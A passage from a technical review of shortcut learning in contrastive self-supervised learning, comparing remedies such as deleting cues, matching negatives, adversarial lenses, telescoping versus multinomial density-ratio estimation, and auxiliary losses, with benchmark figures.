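Adding the lens to SimCLR lowered accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark. Accuracy stayed below ordinary SimCLR's 68.9 per cent at every setting and fell further as the lens made larger changes. The lens mostly blurred the pictures and weakened their colours, much as SimCLR's own alterations do, so it added little. Two other measures improved, which ImageNet accuracy alone would not have shown. The share of decisions based on shape rose from 28.9 to over 40 per cent, and the average score on 19 other tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5. Nearly all of the gain in the average score came from specialised and structured tasks, while the score on natural photographs fell slightly.

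### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Example | What the designer must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cue | Removing the difference between green and magenta | What the cue is | No later task can use the deleted feature |
| Match the cue across positives and negatives | Negatives from the same recording | Which examples share it | The encoder may discard it |
| Train an adversary against it | The lens | How much change to allow | Easy but useful features also suffer |
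| Split the comparison into harder ones | Telescoping density-ratio estimation | How to construct data between the two extremes | Extra classifiers, and errors away from their training data |
| Add a loss that needs the missing variables | Predicting a robot's actions | What is missing, or a target that depends on it | Extra data or labels, and a possible return of the nuisance |

Deleting the cue is the simplest remedy when the cue is known. The colour projection used for patch position removes chromatic aberration, but an encoder trained on such images can't learn to tell a green leaf from a grey one. Deleting part of the network can also help. *Sonata* (2025) trains encoders for point clouds, which describe a scene as a set of points in space. It found that these encoders relied too much on simple geometric cues. Removing the decoder, the part of the network that rebuilds fine spatial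 detail, raised the linear probing score from 20.7 to 60.4 per cent, but the network lost some of its ability to combine detail with wider context. *Sonata* restores part of this ability by passing coarse features back up to finer scales, which adds no trainable parameters.

Matching keeps the cue in the data but makes it useless for the comparison. Per-session classifiers and negatives from the same trajectory both work this way. The designer doesn't have to describe the cue, but needs a grouping that holds it constant. Tonmoy describes a 2024 method that uses the encoder itself to cluster observations, then draws each observation's negatives from its own cluster. This could match a cue that nobody has identified, as long as the cue mostly determines the clusters. But by Robinson and colleagues' second proposition, the encoder tends to lose whatever observations in the same cluster share,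 so clustering by the intended variable would remove the information the designer wanted to keep.

Adversarial methods need less prior knowledge. One such method, implicit feature modification, is among the few remedies that a separate team has tested, and it only partly succeeded in Bleeker and colleagues' experiments. When labels for the nuisance exist, other methods train an extra classifier or a parallel model to capture it, so that the main network can ignore it. *Invisible Shortcuts* instead targets metadata traces by adding a contrastive term after the original training.

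After any of these remedies, the network may switch to the next easiest cue. When Wei and colleagues blacked out the borders of their videos, the network could still use the camera's movement. Most evidence of such switching comes from cases like this one, where researchers already had a second cue in mind. Repeating the nuisance probes after every fix takes little effort, but it detects a new shortcut only if one of the probes tests for it.

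### Splitting one easy comparison into several hard ones

Telescoping density-ratio estimation is the method that preserved accuracy in the experiment with grids of handwritten letters. Rhodes and colleagues designed it to cross the density chasm between two distributions, $p_0$ and $p_m$. They construct intermediate datasets and write the density ratio as a product:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

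A separate classifier estimates each factor, and the classifiers share most of one network. Neighbouring datasets overlap, so each classifier has a hard task and has to estimate its ratio accurately. Multiplying the estimates gives the original ratio.

One way to create the intermediate data is to blend random pairs of points,

$$x_k=\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;x_0+\alpha_k x_m,$$

with $\alpha_k$ rising from 0 to 1. Another is to replace the parts of $x_0$ with the parts of $x_m$ one at a time.

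In the earlier example of a broad and a peaked Gaussian, the telescoping estimate was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier's was with 100,000. With 320 correlated variables, Rhodes and colleagues accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, far beyond the limit for a single classifier. On the letter grids, a linear probe on the telescoping representation was always more than 97 per cent accurate.

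The grid result may be due as much to how the intermediate datasets were built as to the smaller steps between them. The experiment swapped one letter at a time, so neighbouring datasets differed only in whether that letter matched its partner. Each classifier therefore had to use a different letter, and recognising the other letters couldn't help it. In effect, the method matched every letter except one across positives and negatives. This works when the designer knows which part of the input holds which variable, as in a grid, but data from sensors that each record a mixture of all the sources can't be divided this way.

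Srivastava and colleagues identified another problem. Each classifier trains on data from its two neighbours, but the product needs all of them to be accurate at the same point. A point from $p_0$ may lie far from the last classifier's training data. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but reported that it did no harm in their experiments. It did cause errors in the newer tests. With two narrow Gaussians, every classifier in the chain was accurate on its own training data, but the combined estimate was far off.

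The alternative is to train a single classifier to distinguish all the datasets, including the intermediate ones, so that it has examples from every part of the chain. If each class has the same number of points, the difference between two classes' scores gives their log density ratio, as in TCL. The broad Cauchy class that fixed the earlier Gaussian example was a simple case of this method. The table compares estimates of the divergence or mutual information, in nats.

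| Distributions | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, far apart | 200.3 | 21.7 | 136.1 | 203.3 |
| One variable, further apart | 355.8 | 20.2 | 208.1 | 360.4 |
| 40 variables, different means | 100 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 120.0 |
| 320 variables, same means | 80 | 23.5 | 72.9 | 87.8 |
| 320 variables, different means | 240 | 24.9 | 100.2 | 217.1 |

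Telescoping was about as accurate as the multinomial method for 320 variables with the same means, which is close to the setting Rhodes and colleagues originally tested. It was much less accurate than the multinomial method when the means differed. Segments whose means drift apart resemble this harder case.

On the letter grids, the multinomial method reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, while telescoping reached 91 per cent with four letters and 85 per cent with nine. Both telescoping figures conflict with the original result of over 97 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues gave both methods the same encoder but don't explain the gap. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann co-wrote both papers, so the comparison isn't an independent evaluation of either method.

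The multinomial method comes without error bounds, and its results depend heavily on the choice of intermediate data. On the four-letter grids, merging three intermediate classes into one lowered the probe's accuracy from 100 to 86.7 per cent. Neither paper applies its method to time segments. Blending the sensor readings of two segments would generally create points whose underlying sources are no longer independent, so the equations behind TCL would apply only to the scores of the original segments.

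### Adding a loss that needs the missing variables

If a network can solve the auxiliary task without representing a variable, adding another loss can make it represent that variable. A reconstruction loss kept the network representing handwritten digits when random bits offered a shortcut, and an action-prediction loss made video encoders represent movement. But reconstruction also makes the network represent sensor noise, and action prediction failed to capture the ball in Pong because the player doesn't control it.

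*Zero-Flow Encoders* proposes the more general requirement that two views of an image, $v_1$ and $v_2$, should be independent once the representation $f(v_2)$ is known. This means $f(v_2)$ should contain everything in $v_2$ that helps predict $v_1$. The paper reports that an encoder trained this way did not learn the watermark shortcut that drove SimCLR's loss to zero.

The requirement alone can't explain that result. A unique watermark identifies the original image, and two random alterations of an image are independent once the image is known. An encoder that reads only the watermark would therefore satisfy the requirement perfectly. If the method does resist watermarks, that resistance must come from the network or the training process, and it may not hold on other datasets.

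Zaliaduonis and colleagues correct InfoNCE for the regions that positive pairs can't reach, and prove that encoders which preserve the latent variables are then among the best solutions. Distorted encoders can still be among them, so the network's architecture has to favour an encoder that preserves the latent variables. Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit this account, since the choice of architecture mattered more when the image alterations were less varied.
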